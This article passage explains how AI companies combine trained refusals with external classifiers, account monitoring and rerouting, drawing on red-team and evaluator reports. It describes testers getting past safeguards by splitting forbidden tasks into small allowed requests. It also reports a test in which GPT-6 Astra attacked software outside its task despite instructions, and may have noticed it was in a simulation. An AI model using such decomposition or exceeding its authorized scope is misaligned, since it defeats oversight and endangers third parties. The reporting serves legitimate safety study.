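With the prompt, Fable 5.1 gave about one-eleventh as many harmful responses as without it, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. Without the prompt, the newer Fable did worse than the older one. The two did equally well with it, so testing only the app would have missed the decline. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the responses it counted as harmful discouraged the user from going ahead.

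Account monitoring is useful when no single request reveals the user's goal. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible ways around its safeguards. In ten of them, the testers split a forbidden task into small requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as explaining a type of flaw. Four of those attempts ended in a working attack, each time with help from a weaker model. A classifier that judges each conversation separately has little basis for flagging such requests. Monitoring a whole account could connect them, unless the attacker spreads them over several accounts.

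A company can also use what it learns about an account to change the model's later answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model so that it can be made to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. A developer could do this by training the model to respond to an instruction in its input. The model could then refuse a request from one user and answer the same request from another, with no change to its weights.

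### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 together, with identical weights. Fable is for general use. Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted people and organizations can use it directly. Anthropic had released the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same way in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the two shared an underlying model, but that Fable 5 sent certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

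Mythos 5.1 and Fable have the same weights, so any difference between their responses to the same prompt has to come from something outside the model or from chance. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had to turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks. With its safeguards off, it succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic didn't publish a score for Fable because the classifiers fired consistently on every cybersecurity test and Opus 4.8 took over. According to Anthropic, Fable therefore performs nearly identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

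The filters in this case restrict an ability that the training left in place. Mythos itself still declines some requests, and in Anthropic's tests it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The system card at one point describes Mythos as having "no safeguards", a phrase that refers to the components around the model. Anthropic calls a version without trained refusals "helpful-only".

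### Tests with the filters switched off

Outsiders can rarely tell a product's trained behaviour from the effects of its filters, because they see only the final output, though government testers sometimes can. The UK AI Security Institute says that companies usually deploy their leading models with filters, and that it can have these disabled as a trusted partner. It adds that the public doesn't get the unfiltered models.

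AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally attacked software outside its task.

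The result shows that Astra's training alone didn't reliably keep it within the limits of this task. It doesn't measure how often the released product would do the same, because the test ran without the classifiers and OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behavior. AISI also warns that the model may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But a model can improve on ordinary work and get worse in an unusual setting, which is a reason to be careful with any single figure for how well it behaves.

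A test of the next model separated the layers more fully. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, received several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards. One of its benchmarks asks for help in evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives these refusal rates:

| Variant | Requests refused |
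|---|---|
| No biological safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused all these requests with the classifiers off, so the 2.1% was a serious failure of the model's own refusals. Users of the finished product wouldn't have noticed, because the classifiers blocked the requests. But it would have mattered to anyone who got past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and to trusted customers for whom OpenAI had turned them off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied the updated version before the public launch.

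### DeepSeek's app and its downloadable model

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can compare the model on its own with the company's deployed system. In January 2025, users of the Chinese company DeepSeek's app reported that its R1 model would begin to answer a politically sensitive question, then the app would delete the text and suggest another subject. The deletion has to come from software around the model, because a model that writes one token at a time can't delete text already on the screen.

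In *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (2025), Zeyi Yang of *Wired* compared the app with copies of R1 running elsewhere. The copies didn't have the app's filter, so nothing deleted their answers, but they still avoided some subjects or repeated the Chinese government's position, which suggests that training shaped their answers. The comparison is imperfect because people who run "R1" on a home computer usually run one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, so some differences in the answers may come from the model's size.

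Removing R1's trained behavior took more work than leaving the app to avoid its filtering. Perplexity, an American search company, had experts identify about 300 censored topics, collected some 40,000 prompts and trained R1 further to answer them. It released the result in February 2025 as R1 1776.

### Answers that a filter can't write

Unlike a filter that only passes or blocks drafts, a trained model can decline part of a request and help with the rest, as in the wasps' nest example.

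OpenAI introduced a method for teaching such partial answers with GPT-5 in 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier training asked the wrong question. It taught the model to judge whether a request was harmful and then to comply fully or refuse. This works poorly when the same question, such as which cleaning products produce a poisonous gas when mixed, could come from a worried parent or a poisoner. Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, the reward is in essence a product:

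reward = helpfulness × safety

A detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 and 1, for a reward of 0.2, and a safe partial answer 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. Suppose the reference model writes the dangerous answer 60% of the time, the refusal 30% and the partial answer 10%. With these invented numbers and β at 0.1, the reweighting formula gives:

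| | Dangerous answer | Bare refusal | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Perfect filter with resampling | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Safe-completion training | 0.5% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

The filter handles the dangerous answer better, but three-quarters of its users get a bare refusal because it can only choose among answers the model already tends to write. Yuan and colleagues report that safe-completion training made models more helpful and their remaining failures less severe. OpenAI still uses the approach, as described in the "Safe Completions" section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

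Partial answers are harder to judge than refusals. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose of an illegal drug but described how to make an injection safer. Some doctors would call that good advice, but Anthropic, which graded strictly, often counted such detail as harmful. In the DNA benchmark, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced a dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio points out that the user could apply the same help to the dangerous sequence.

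A filter can send a request to another model instead of blocking it. When Fable passes a request to Opus 4.8, the user gets an answer, though it may be partial. Opus 4.8 writes that answer, so its training determines what the answer leaves out.

### Telling a block from a refusal

A program that calls a model through a company's interface can often tell a filter's block from a trained refusal, even where a person reading the chat can't, because the response includes a short code for why the text ended. The companies' developer documentation from 2025 describes these conventions:

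| Interface | When a filter steps in | When the model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The stop reason is "refusal" | Ordinary text with a normal stop reason |
| OpenAI | The finish reason is "content_filter" | Usually ordinary text with a normal finish reason |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | An error for a blocked prompt, "content_filter" for a blocked answer | Usually ordinary text with a normal finish reason |

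Anthropic's "refusal" code means that a classifier stopped the response. A refusal written by Claude itself is marked like any other completed answer, so a developer who used only this code to count refusals would miss every trained one.

Developers using OpenAI's interface can require the model to answer in a fixed data format, such as a form with a name and a price. A refusal doesn't fit such a form, so OpenAI added a separate "refusal" field for the model's own words when it declines. The field lets software easily detect a trained refusal, which is written by the model and not by a filter.

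Rerouting can also hide the filter's decision. If Opus 4.8 answers a request that Fable's classifiers flagged, the text may be an ordinary answer or an ordinary refusal, so readers can't tell from the text alone that a classifier was involved. Companies revise these codes, so anyone who relies on them needs to check the current documentation.

### Separate entries in official documents

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models, gives examples of ways to reduce risk. It lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs separately from changing the model's behavior, for instance by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests. Filtering the training data and releasing a model in stages are also separate examples.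 A company that tells regulators only about its input and output filters therefore hasn't told them whether it also changed the model's behavior, and vice versa.

Companies make the same division in their own documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has one part on the model's data and training and another on safeguards. A companion page, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lists model alignment and blocking safeguards as separate measures, alongside isolated test environments and monitoring.

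### Changing the rules and releasing the weights

A company can change a filter's threshold in hours, or turn the filter off for one customer, without changing the language model. Adding a new classifier takes longer, since someone has to train and test it. Changing the model's own behaviour usually means training it again. This can alter unrelated answers, so the company should then retest the whole model.

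Retraining doesn't have to be slow. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on October 30, 2026, and received updated versions of the model on November 6. OpenAI may have restored the refusals by training the model further or by moving a boundary that earlier training had made adjustable. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying that it "adjusted both models' refusal boundaries" after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. A company can move an adjustable boundary quickly, but only within the range that training produced.

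Trained behaviour has the advantage over filters once a company releases a model's weights. The filter stays on the company's servers, so a user who downloads the model can run it without one. The trained refusals come with the download, but the user can weaken them by fine-tuning. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, which work with biological sequences instead of text, but that it wouldn't necessarily survive fine-tuning either.

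Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as releasing them, and the most capable models now have abilities worth stealing. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The network was small and had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the models could break into any real company. But a thief with a copy of the weights could use the ability shown in the test without OpenAI's classifiers or account monitoring.

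An attacker may not need the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a second model on the outputs of the first. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the second model can learn the first one's abilities without inheriting its safeguards. The second model runs on someone else's computers, so the original filter doesn't apply to it. Whoever trains it can also leave the original model's refusals out of the training data.
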